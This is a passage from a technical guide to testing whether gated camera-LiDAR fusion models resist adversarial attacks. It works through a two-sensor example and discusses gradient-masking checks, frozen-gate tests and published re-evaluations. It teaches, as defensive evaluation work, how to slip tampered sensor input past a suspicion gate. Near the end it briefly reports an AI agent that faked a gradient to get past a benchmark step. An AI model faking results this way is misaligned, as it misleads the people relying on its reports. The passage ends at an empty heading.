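on the real model for several step sizes h, from one intensity level up to ε. The tester compares its sign with that of the surrogate's prediction, ⟨ĝ, u⟩, where ĝ is the surrogate gradient. At small h the two may disagree, because the gate hasn't switched and the true effect of the selection is still zero. Agreement matters at the step sizes where the gate does switch. If the signs match on only about half of those inputs, the surrogate is no better than a coin toss, and the tester should change T, use the exact losses Lᵢ or target one branch at a time.

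Plain PGD, without a surrogate, is a useful baseline. If it breaks an input that survives the surrogate attack, the surrogate is misleading the search on that input, and the tester should count the input as broken. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often takes more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly wrong, and they ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. A surrogate attack that stops after 40 steps while the loss is still rising does not measure the gate's robustness.

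## A two-sensor example worked through by hand

A model with only two numbers for the attacker to change is small enough to follow these attacks one step at a time. The model is invented, and so are all its numbers. A car's camera and LiDAR both see the same object, and each branch gives the object a score, with a positive score meaning that the object is there. The LiDAR score is v = 1, and the attacker can't touch it. The attacker can change two features of the camera image by δ₁ and δ₂, each between −0.5 and 0.5. These changes determine the camera score c and a suspicion score q, which measures how tampered-with the image looks:

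c = 1 + 6δ₁

q = −3δ₁ − 4δ₂

If q is below 0.5, the gate accepts the camera and the output is the average of the two scores, F = (c + v)/2 = 1 + 3δ₁. Otherwise the gate rejects the camera and F = v = 1. The car misses the object if F is below 0.

To hide the object, the attacker has to push δ₁ below −1/3. That alone raises q above 1, so the gate rejects the camera. Raising the second feature lowers the suspicion without affecting the camera score. To get the camera past the gate, the attacker needs δ₂ above 0.125 when δ₁ is −1/3, and above 0.25 when δ₁ is −0.5. The lowest F within the limits is −0.5, so the model is not robust.

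Each attack below tries to lower F with sign steps of 0.1, and starts from the clean image unless stated otherwise.

### Plain PGD stalls after two steps

On the clean image, the gate accepts the camera and the gradient of F is (3, 0). The first step goes to (−0.1, 0), where q = 0.3 and F = 0.7. The gradient is still (3, 0), so the second step goes to (−0.2, 0), where q = 0.6. The gate now rejects the camera, F returns to 1 and the gradient becomes (0, 0), so the attack stays there for all remaining steps. Smaller steps would also fail, because with δ₂ = 0 the gate rejects the camera as soon as δ₁ reaches −1/6, where F is still 0.5.

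If the suspicion instead depends only on the first feature, q = −3δ₁, plain PGD produces the same log as before, with F = 1, then 0.7, then 1 with a zero gradient. This model is robust, because no allowed change lowers F to 0.5 or below, but the output of plain PGD doesn't distinguish it from the earlier, weak model.

Some automatic checks would miss the problem as well. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six signs that an attack has failed. The first, checked before the attack starts, is an input gradient that is zero or can't be computed. That check misses the problem here because the gradient at the clean image is (3, 0) and becomes zero only two steps later. The sixth sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the change, when it should always succeed. That sign does appear here, because plain PGD stalls at (−0.2, 0) before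 using up its budget, so removing the limit makes no difference.

### BPDA finds the second feature

The BPDA attack here uses a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.5 in the backward pass, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.5 − q)/0.5)). The output can be written F = 1 + 3δ₁h, where h is 1 if the gate accepts the camera and 0 if not. The product rule then gives a content term of h·(3, 0) and a gate term of

3δ₁ · p(1 − p)/0.5 · (3, 4)

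The factor 3δ₁ in the gate term is half the difference between the two sensors' scores. The scores are equal on the clean image, so the gate term is zero and the first step is the same as in plain PGD. That step moves δ to (−0.1, 0), where the camera score is 0.4 and the LiDAR score is 1. There p is 0.599 and p(1 − p)/0.5 is 0.48, so the gate term is −0.3 × 0.48 × (3, 4), or about (−0.43, −0.58).

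| Point (δ₁, δ₂) | q | F | Content term | Gate term | Sum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 | (3, 0) | (−0.43, −0.58) | (2.57, −0.58) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.4 | (3, 0) | (−0.82, −1.10) | (2.18, −1.10) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 | (3, 0) | (−1.16, −1.54) | (1.84, −1.54) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
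| (−0.4, 0.3) | 0 | −0.2 | | | | object missed |

The two terms push the first feature in opposite directions. The content term pushes it down, which weakens the camera score, and the gate term pushes it up, which makes the image less suspicious. The content term is larger throughout, so the feature goes down. Only the gate term involves the second feature. Its value is small at the second point, −0.58, but the sign step still moves both features by the same 0.1. A fifth step would reach (−0.5, 0.4), where F is −0.5, its lowest possible value.

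The temperature hardly matters here. For the first three steps after the clean image, no temperature makes the gate term large enough to reverse the direction of δ₁, so the path is the same unless the temperature is so low that the gate term rounds to zero. The surrogate can also restart the stalled attack. At (−0.2, 0), where plain PGD has no gradient, BPDA's gate term is about (−0.89, −1.19). The next step therefore moves to (−0.1, 0.1), which the gate accepts, and three more steps reach (−0.4, 0.4) with F = −0.2.

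BPDA depends on the gate accepting the clean image. Suppose a little dirt on the lens raised the camera's starting suspicion to 0.6. The gate would reject the camera, making the content term zero, and the sensors would still agree, making the gate term zero. BPDA would stall on its first step. A random start or a loss on the suspicion score would usually prevent this.

### Adding the suspicion score to the objective

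The simplest such loss is the weighted sum F + λq, which the attacker lowers. While the gate accepts the camera, the gradient of this loss is (3 − 3λ, −4λ).

With λ = 0.5, the gradient is (1.5, −2). Each step lowers δ₁ by 0.1 and raises δ₂ by 0.1, and the fourth step reaches (−0.4, 0.4) with F = −0.2. With λ = 2, the gradient is (−3, −8), so each step raises both features. After five steps the attack is at (0.5, 0.5), where the suspicion q is −3.5 and F is 2.5. The attack has made the camera image look fully trustworthy and the object more obvious than at the start. Because q is 4 points below the threshold, this is an extreme case of what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste.

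The attack succeeds for every λ between 0 and 1, following the same path as at λ = 0.5, because only the signs of the gradient matter. It fails at λ = 1, where δ₁ doesn't move and F stays at 1, and at larger values. A tester who tried only λ = 2 would wrongly report a robust model and couldn't detect the mistake from the objective, which still falls. Trying 0.1, 1 and 10 would be enough to break the model. The weighted sum also works in the dirty-lens case. With λ = 0.5 and a starting suspicion of 0.6, the first step raises both features enough for the gate to accept the camera, and the attack succeeds on its sixth step.

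With selective steps, the attack lowers q whenever the gate rejects the camera, and lowers F otherwise:

| Step | Point reached | q | Gate | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.3 | accepts | 0.7 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.6 | rejects | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | accepts | 0.7 |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | accepts | 0.4 |
| 5 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | rejects | 1 |
| 6 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | accepts | 0.4 |
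| 7 | (−0.3, 0.2) | 0.1 | accepts | 0.1 |
| 8 | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | accepts | −0.2 |

At step 5 the suspicion exactly equals the threshold, so rounding in a computer could change the gate's output. That would change the path, but it would still take eight steps.

The attack takes twice as long as the weighted sum because every repair of the suspicion score undoes some of the damage to the camera score. Orthogonal steps avoid this. The gradient of q is (−3, −4), and removing the part of (3, 0) that lies along it leaves (1.92, −1.44). Using the signs of this vector, the attack follows the same path as with λ = 0.5 and succeeds in four steps.

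Step 9, another selective step, lowers δ₁ again and reaches (−0.5, 0.2), where q is 0.7. The gate rejects the camera and F goes back to 1, so a tester who looked only at the last point would miss the success at step 8. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, which returned the last point even when an earlier one had been adversarial.

### Attacking a copy with a different gate

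The result of a transfer attack depends on which copy of the model the attacker uses. If the copy has no gate and always averages the two scores, PGD lowers δ₁ to −0.5 and leaves δ₂ at 0. The attack succeeds on the copy, where F is −0.5, but on the real model q is 1.5, so the gate rejects the camera and F is 1.

Attacking a copy without the selection step has worked on a real model. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked an image classifier that combines predictions from several of its own layers by keeping one ranked score per class. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, at ε = 8/255, PGD with 500 steps left 54.0% accuracy. When they replaced the ranking with a plain average, attacked that copy and tested the resulting images on the original classifier, accuracy fell to 32.6%. The ranking only combined scores,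 so an input that produced wrong scores in most layers also produced a wrong combined result. In the two-sensor model, the gate applies a test that the ungated copy lacks, so an attack on the copy is not optimized to pass it.

A copy with a soft gate does keep that test. If the sigmoid p replaces the hard decision in both the forward and backward passes, PGD on the copy takes the same path as BPDA and reaches (−0.4, 0.3) after four steps. The copy's output there is about 0.12, so it still detects the object while the real model misses it. The tester should therefore run the real model on every point along the path, including points that don't fool the copy.

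### Random draws

A random search doesn't use gradients. Each draw picks δ₁ and δ₂ independently and uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, and the tester runs the model on the result. A draw can succeed only if δ₁ falls between −0.5 and −1/3, a strip 1/6 wide. Across that strip, the width of the range of δ₂ that works shrinks from 0.375 at one edge to 0.25 at the other, averaging 0.3125. Each draw therefore succeeds with probability 0.3125/6, or about 5.2%. Fifty draws all fail with probability 0.948⁵⁰, about 7%, so the search finds at least one success about 93% of the time.

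Plain PGD, meanwhile, can run indefinitely without finding an adversarial input. Athalye and colleagues list it as a sign of obfuscated gradients when 100,000 or more random points include an adversarial input that gradient attacks miss. PGD searches the same set of inputs as random sampling but also uses the gradient, so if it does worse, the gradient must be misleading.

The comparison is fair only if both methods get a similar number of tries. When measuring how hard a test problem is, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) gives random search about as many samples as the attack makes queries. With matched budgets, 40 random draws succeed 88% of the time, while a 40-step run of plain PGD always fails. BPDA needs four steps, and four random draws succeed only 19% of the time.

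Random starts would also let plain PGD succeed in this example. PGD never changes δ₂, so its success depends on the starting value. Any start with δ₂ above 0.25 succeeds, as do some with δ₂ between 0.125 and 0.25, which together make up about a third of all starts. Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points work well in practice. Ten starts would break this model about 98% of the time, without a surrogate or a gate loss.

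### Why random search fails on a real image

Both of these successes depend on the example having only two features. Suppose the first feature is the average of 100 pixels and the second is the average of another 100, and the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.5. The gradient attacks follow the same paths as before, because all the pixels in a group have the same gradient sign and move together, so the averages still change by 0.1 per step.

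In a random draw, by contrast, the pixel changes now almost cancel out. The average of 100 independent changes has a standard deviation of only 0.029, and the attacker needs that average to reach −0.333. That is more than 11 standard deviations away, so the chance is below 1 in 10²⁸. Even noise that moves each pixel by the full 0.5 in a random direction succeeds less than once in a billion tries. Random starts fail for the same reason, with fewer than one in 10,000 beginning at a high enough δ₂.

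Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that a classifier's answer has the same kind of √d gap between noise and a directed attack as a gate's margin. If the boundary between the classes isn't too curved, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long (in the ℓ₂ norm, or straight-line distance) as the best-chosen one to change the answer. An attacker who searches for the best change within a random subspace of m dimensions needs about √(d/m) times the minimum length, which is 10 times when m is 1% of d. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a simple linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstood random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial kind.

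Random search can therefore show that a PGD result is wrong by beating it, but the tester learns very little if it finds nothing. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) reports that 100,000 random points per pair of faces fooled the system on only 0.27% of pairs, and that these pairs were close to the system's limit even without an attack. The paper presents this as evidence that its gradients are sound, but a system with masked gradients would probably have given the same result. Better evidence comes from the paper's BPDA attack, which did only slightly more damage than its ordinary gradient attacks.

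Searches that learn from each try are stronger than random draws. One of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's fixed set uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps only those that raise the loss, and in 17 of 49 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. But such searches can also be too weak to show whether a classifier masks its gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested about a dozen classifiers of small images with a search that estimates the gradient from random probes. The search did less damage than PGD on all but one classifier, and the study concludes that only that one masks its gradients. However, most of the runs used 16 probes per estimate. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a nearly linear loss, such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, so the search's failure to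 beat PGD is weak evidence that the other classifiers don't mask their gradients.

### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Result with two features | Lowest F reached | With 100 pixels per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD from the clean image | Fails, stalls after 2 steps | 0.7 | Same |
| Plain PGD, 10 random starts | Succeeds about 98% of the time | Varies | Succeeds less than 0.1% of the time |
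| BPDA, temperature 0.5 | Succeeds in 4 steps | −0.2 | Same |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Succeeds in 4 steps | −0.2 | Same |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | Fails, ends at F = 2.5 | 1 | Same |
| Selective steps | Succeeds in 8 steps | −0.2 | Same |
| Orthogonal steps | Succeeds in 4 steps | −0.2 | Same |
| PGD on a copy with no gate | Fails on the real model | 0.7 | Same |
| PGD on a copy with a soft gate | Succeeds in 4 steps | −0.2 | Same |
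| 50 random draws | Succeeds about 93% of the time | Varies | Practically never succeeds |

For the attacks that succeed in a fixed number of steps, the table gives F at the first success. Several of these attacks would reach a lower F if they kept running.

### What the example leaves out

Every function in the example is linear, so each gradient stays correct over the whole region where the gate makes the same choice. In a neural network the gradients change from point to point, and a step of 0.1 might overshoot. BPDA would probably need many more than four steps, and the successful attacks could easily rank differently, so the example can't show which of them is best on a real model.

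The example also gives the attacker an easy way past the gate, because the second feature changes only the suspicion score. A real gate may not have such a gap, and finding out whether it does is usually the main purpose of the test. The suspicion score here comes from the camera alone, whereas the gate of Yang and colleagues compares the streams with each other. An attacker who controls only the camera then has to make the image agree with sensors they can't alter, and the difficulty depends on which features the gate compares. In their experiments, a gate that compared features specific to each stream was better at finding the attacked stream than one that compared features trained to match across streams, and the whole model was more accurate when the gate was better at this.

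The jump at the gate's threshold is large here because the camera and the LiDAR disagree strongly by the time the gate switches. Other gated models may not have such a large jump. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) attacked V-MoE, an image classifier with routing inside several of its layers. The attacks changed a sizeable share of the selected experts in each of those layers, but the model's robustness still compared well with that of a similar model without routing. The study suggests that two experts give similar outputs close to the point where the router switches between them. All of V-MoE's experts process the same image, but a fusion gate chooses between sensors, only one of which is under attack, so its branches may disagree much more.

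The LiDAR in the example also detects the object by itself, so the example leaves out attacks that make the gate drop a working camera, as with the distant pedestrian.

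## Checking whether a reported robustness figure can be trusted

A reported robust accuracy of 60% may mean that no allowed change fools the model on 60% of inputs, or that the attack got stuck on many of those inputs. Reading the code takes minutes, while a full attack on every gate setting can take days, so it makes sense to start with the quicker checks.

### Reading the code

The tester first puts the model in inference mode. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) point out in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that a PyTorch model left in training mode still applies dropout, which switches off random units, so it behaves like a random mixture of models.

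Next the tester searches the path from the gate's scores to the output for detached tensors and other code that blocks gradients. The easiest break to overlook is a mask built only from the indices that PyTorch's top-k function returns.

The tester then computes the gradient of the gate's raw scores with respect to each stream. If the gradient is zero for a stream that the gate reads, the tester changes that stream slightly and recomputes the scores. A change in the scores points to a broken gradient chain, while no change points to saturation. If the raw scores have a gradient but the weights don't, the selection is hard, and the attack needs a differentiable surrogate for it or a loss on the raw scores.

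The attack code needs checking too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets as reasons why robustness tests give misleading results. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions. A quick test of any implementation is to run it on an undefended version of the model with every stream open to attack, which should reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

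### The standard checks

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) collects seven properties that a model with sound gradients should have, and the two lists largely overlap. The table gives the checks in rough order of effort.

| Check | Sound result | What another result means |
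|---|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with PGD | PGD does more damage | PGD is stuck |
| Add steps and random restarts | Accuracy falls, then levels off | The attack had not converged |
| Raise ε until there is no limit | Accuracy falls steadily, to zero if every stream is open | The search is failing, since a larger budget includes every smaller change |
| Plot the loss around the input | A slope the attack can follow | Spikes, plateaus or cliffs make the gradient a poor guide |
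| Run random search | It finds nothing that PGD missed | The gradient is misleading |
| Run attacks that use no gradients | They do less damage than PGD | The gradient is misleading |

The check on ε needs changing for a single-source attack. Athalye and colleagues expect any classifier to fail when the size of the change is unlimited, but this assumes that the attacker controls the whole input. If the attacker can change only the camera image, the LiDAR still shows the truck, and a good gate keeps giving the right answer. The tester should therefore run the check twice, with no limit on the change either time. With all streams open to attack, accuracy should reach zero. With one stream open, it should fall at least to about the oracle's level, because the attacker could replace the image with a blank one, and no model can then beat the best model that uses the remaining streams. If accuracy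 stays well above the oracle's, the attack is failing.

A gate can also make measured accuracy rise with ε, because if an attack ignores the gate, its larger changes are more likely to be rejected. The tester can correct the curve by counting every adversarial input that succeeds at one ε as a success at all larger ones.

Adding steps shows whether an attack has converged, but not whether the model is robust. Boenisch and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one example. On one architecture with heavy noise, PGD at ε = 0.3 stopped improving after about 10 steps and never reached 100% success. An earlier study had taken such plateaus as a sign of robustness. Boenisch and colleagues attribute them to gradient masking, and found no plateau on a second architecture. An attack on a robust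 model would also level off at a fixed ε, so a plateau alone can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking.

The one-step comparison catches some severe cases. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only against one-step attacks at 16/255. Its accuracy was 71.0% on clean images, 88.5% under a one-step attack of the same size, and 0.0% under PGD. When the gate is hard, the same comparison can miss the problem. In the two-sensor example, a single step of 0.5 lands where the gate rejects the camera, so the one-step attack fails, as plain PGD does.

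Attacks without gradients can be too weak to reveal anything. For a classifier trained by Adversarial Interpolation, Gomes measured 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 73.0% under a search that estimates gradients from random probes. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%, although the similarity of the first two results would reassure most testers. The check on ε did reveal the problem here, since doubling the budget lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points and 4% of images survived PGD with no limit on the budget. Random search is weaker still on real images, as the 100-pixel version of the two-sensor example showed, so only a successful attack counts as evidence.

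The tester can plot the loss surface by computing the loss on a grid spanned by two directions. For a gated model, useful choices are the direction that raises the target branch's gate margin fastest and the one that raises that branch's own task loss fastest. A single cliff in an otherwise smooth plot is the gate's boundary, which a surrogate or an attack with a fixed target can handle. Spikes across the whole plot suggest randomness or selection in many layers.

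Gomes proposes a measure of the same thing that takes less computation, the cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step attack and by PGD. The similarity was 0.72 for a classifier trained against PGD, 0.48 for one with moderate masking and 0.07 for one with severe masking. But an ordinary undefended classifier scored 0.06, so a low value is suspicious only in a model that appears robust. The measure also fails when a hard gate has excluded the attacked stream, because the gradient is zero and there is no direction to compare.

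### How a model can pass the checklist and still be weak

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs of gradient obfuscation might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defense was free of it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample from image classification called *parametric noise injection*, which adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

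Popovic and colleagues trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, using adversarial training at ε = 4/255. Under PGD with 10 steps and five restarts, the plain network kept 50.94% accuracy and the noisy one 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. The noise had therefore reduced robustness by about six points, although the first attack had shown a gain of almost ten. They took the clean checklist result from the designers' paper and did not repeat the checks on their own models, so the counterexample combines two sets of experiments.

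Each sign on the list compares one attack with another, so the comparisons look normal if all the attacks share a flaw. With noise, the attacks all lacked averaging. With a hard gate, one-step attacks, PGD with more steps and PGD at a larger ε all lack the gate term.

Boytsov and colleagues found gradient masking in a fully differentiable model. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoising network adversarially for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate. The denoising network had a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 for one such model and for an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random on each run.

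| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 70%, with averaging and Square Attack added |
| Square Attack, a random search that keeps improvements | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with finite differences | 5% | 64% |
| BPDA, skipping the front end in the backward pass | 0% | 3% |

The standard checks expose the single model. Gradient-free attacks broke it, and its accuracy didn't reach zero even when ε covered the full range of pixel values. The ensemble is harder to judge. Square Attack compares the results of successive runs, and random switching between models makes those comparisons noisy. Even an ensemble of three ordinary classifiers without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, though plain PGD cut it to 2%. When Boytsov and colleagues put the front end before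 adversarially trained classifiers, the ensemble scored 90.8% under all of their AutoAttack runs and 18.2% under a transfer attack that bypassed the front end. A tester who saw a warning sign would know that the figure was too high, but not by how much.

This result weakens the argument in *Divided We Fall* that its soft-gated image classifier does not mask gradients. The paper differentiates through the whole model and notes that inference is deterministic, so averaging over random draws changes nothing. But the model could still have learned to mask gradients in training, as the front end did. The reported robustness may be right, but an attack without gradients and a transfer attack from a simplified copy of the model would be better evidence.

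### Following the gate during an attack

At every step of the attack, the tester should log each branch's score, the gate's choice, the loss and the size of each stream's gradient. If the gate drops the attacked stream and that stream's gradient falls to zero, plain PGD has stalled, so the input's survival is not evidence of robustness. If the gate's choice flips back and forth, the attack is wasting steps and needs a fixed target branch. If the choice never changes, the gate may be stable, or the attack may never have pushed it to switch. Running the attack with the gate loss alone can help tell these two cases apart.

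For top-k gates, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* measures partial changes in which branches are selected. It divides the number of branches selected both before and after the attack by the number selected at either time, then subtracts the average of this ratio from one. Under top-2 selection, replacing one of the two branches leaves one shared branch out of three, a change of 67%, so rates for different values of k aren't comparable. A high rate isn't necessarily a failure, because swapping branches with similar outputs can be harmless.

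### The frozen-gate attack

The frozen-gate attack measures how much of the robustness comes from the gate. The tester computes the weights on the clean input, holds them constant and maximises

L( Σᵢ wᵢ(x) eᵢ(x+δ), y )

When the fusion weights are held constant, the gate's selection can't change, so PGD works as it would on an ordinary network. The tester then evaluates the resulting inputs twice, once with the weights frozen and once with the gate free to change them.

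A hypothetical model has 20% accuracy on attacked inputs with its gate frozen and 75% on the same inputs with the gate free. The gate seems to add 55 points, but only against an attacker who ignores it. If a joint attack on the gate and the task leaves 25%, the gate adds about five points against an attacker who targets it. A joint attack that left 80% would be too weak to count, because the first attack's inputs already reduce the model with its gate free to 75%. If the joint attack left 10%, the gate would be making the model less robust, because the attacker would do more damage by changing the gate than by leaving it alone.

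Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a closely related branch-only attack on image classifiers, but they report only the accuracy of the complete model. Their figures therefore don't show how much of the robustness came from the gate and how much from the branches.

A frozen-gate attack can't damage an input on which the gate already excludes the attacked stream, as long as that stream has no other route to the output. The tester should report those inputs separately, or they will raise the frozen-gate robustness figure even though they don't test the branches.

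### Forcing each setting and comparing with the oracle

With a hard gate at the fusion stage, the tester can also force each setting in turn, including those the gate would never choose. If the tester forces the LiDAR-only setting and perturbs the camera input, the output should stay exactly the same. If it changes, the camera has another route into the model that even a perfect gate couldn't block.

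The forced settings also give a lower reference point for robust accuracy. The tester attacks the model under each setting as an ordinary network, then counts the inputs that survive all of them. On those inputs the gate's choice doesn't matter. Suppose 30% of inputs survive every setting and the gated model's reported robust accuracy is 70%. The other 40 points depend on the claim that the attacker can't steer the gate to a weak setting within ε, so those inputs are the ones to attack longest with the gate loss. The 30% can understate the gated model's robustness because it also counts successful attacks that the gate would have rejected.

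The comparison with the oracle is most informative when made input by input. If the gated model fails on an input where the oracle succeeds, the gate has let the attacked stream corrupt the output, or the clean branch is worse than a model trained for the clean stream alone. At a small ε, it is plausible for the gated model to succeed on some inputs where the oracle fails, but these cases should disappear as ε grows. If they don't, the attack is weak.

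### Splitting results by gate state

A single robust accuracy figure combines gate failures with branch failures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate the two for image classifiers in which a router picks a subset of channels in each of several layers. They adversarially trained only the routers, attacked the model with 50-step PGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and checked whether the attack had changed the selection in any layer. They report the top-left figure, the top-row total (76.27%) and the robust accuracy (37.64%). The other figures come from subtraction.

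| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Every selection unchanged | 31.74% | 44.53% |
| Some selection changed | 5.90% | 17.83% |

The routing stayed the same under attack on three quarters of the images, but the model still got more than half of those wrong. A tester who looked only at the routing would have called the model fairly robust. Chen and colleagues then trained the rest of the network adversarially as well. This made the predictions more robust but the routers less robust, which is a good reason to repeat the gate tests whenever someone retrains the branches.

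A fusion test needs a slightly different split, because what matters is whether the gate still uses the attacked stream.

| Gate's choice under attack | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the attacked stream | The branch resisted, or the attack on its content was weak | The gate let the corrupted stream through |
| Excludes the attacked stream | The defense worked, or PGD stalled there | The remaining streams were not enough, or the attacked stream has another route |

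Plain PGD on a hard gate tends to put many inputs in the lower-left cell. Before counting those inputs as robust, the tester should rerun them with a loss that pushes the gate back toward the attacked stream. The tester should also compare inputs in the lower-right cell with their clean runs. If the gate used both streams in the clean run and the output was correct, the attack succeeded by making the gate drop a working sensor.

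After these runs, the tester has a grid with one row per input and one column per attack. Robust accuracy is the share of rows with no failure in any column. If the model is random at inference, an input can fail by chance, so the tester should run each saved input many times and average the results before filling in the grid.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used several of these checks together when they re-evaluated an image classifier with a selection step, a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. The defense stacks several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, attaches a small classifier to each of several layers, and combines the layers' scores with a function called CrossMax.

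CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores, so that the layer's top class gets zero. Then, for each class, it subtracts that class's highest remaining score across layers. Finally, it outputs the third-highest result for each class. For example, if the scores for "cat" after the first step are −1, −2, −4 and −5 across four layers, the output for "cat" is −4 − (−1) = −3.

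Only two of the four layers affect that result. A small change to the layer with −2 or −5 has no effect, and raising the top layer's score from −1 to −0.5 lowers the result to −3.5. An attacker who wants the model to answer "cat" therefore gets a gradient that pushes down the "cat" score of the layer that scores it highest. When the ranking changes, the output of CrossMax stays continuous and only its gradient jumps, whereas the output of a hard fusion gate can jump as well.

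Two existing tests contradicted the original evidence that the defense was robust. The defense had shown high accuracy under AutoAttack, and unlimited attacks on a blank image had produced pictures that resembled the target class, which often happens with robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues plotted the loss over a slice of the input space and found it full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother but left a local minimum in the attack's way. Averaging over many random draws left small spikes but gave the surface a large-scale shape that an attack could follow.

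They also ran a unit test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every input has a nearby adversarial example, then runs the original attack on the altered model. A sound attack should find nearly all of these planted examples. The original evaluation code passed this test on only 60% of inputs.

A tester can adapt the idea to a gate by picking a known change within ε, shifting the gate's threshold so that this change barely flips its choice, and checking whether the gate attack finds a flip. If the attack finds none, its failure on the real gate is not evidence of robustness.

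The table shows accuracy at ε = 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over 10 runs. Each row from PGD to the margin loss builds on the one before it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers, test on the real model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
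| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

No single change accounts for the drop. Removing CrossMax from the copy mattered most on CIFAR-10, but that change alone would have left the estimate about three times too high.

The first version of the re-evaluation ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output, so the total change could reach ten times the allowed ε. Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defense and data.

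### Whether software can design the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the particular defense. AutoAttack, a fixed suite, left 61.8% accuracy on a model that a tailored attack cut to 10.9%, which supports their view. Newer suites such as *Auto-ART* (2026) automate more of the testing, but the hard part is noticing what a defense does to the gradient and adapting the attack to it.

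AI agents that write their own attack code can attempt that part. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent had to get the model running, make it differentiable, take one gradient step to check that the direction was useful, and then build an iterative attack. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the published defenses, got 31 of the 51 running, made 22 differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13, and broke 11 (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the published defenses.

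The failures matter for anyone testing a hard gate because, when an agent couldn't make a running model differentiable, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable part with no obvious replacement. One agent wrapped such a part in a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. When a defense obfuscated its gradients, the agents never found the right fix.

These results date from early 2025 and understate what agents can do now. In a later version of the same benchmark (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the published defenses. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms, and proposes such automated search as the minimum for evaluating a defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that expert humans still routinely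 beat automated attacks on language models, but that simple algorithms written by humans worked far better than any manual attempt on image defenses. Fusion models, like image models, take mostly continuous inputs, so the image results are probably the better guide.

The 2020 claim is too strong about what is possible, because agents have already broken more than a third of a set of real defenses, but it still holds as advice about evidence. When an agent breaks a gated model, anyone can confirm it by running the saved inputs through the real model. When an agent fails, it may only be because it never got a gradient through the gate. Agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the early tests, so adding one as an extra column in the grid is cheap, but a person still has to read the attack it wrote.

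### What a credible report contains

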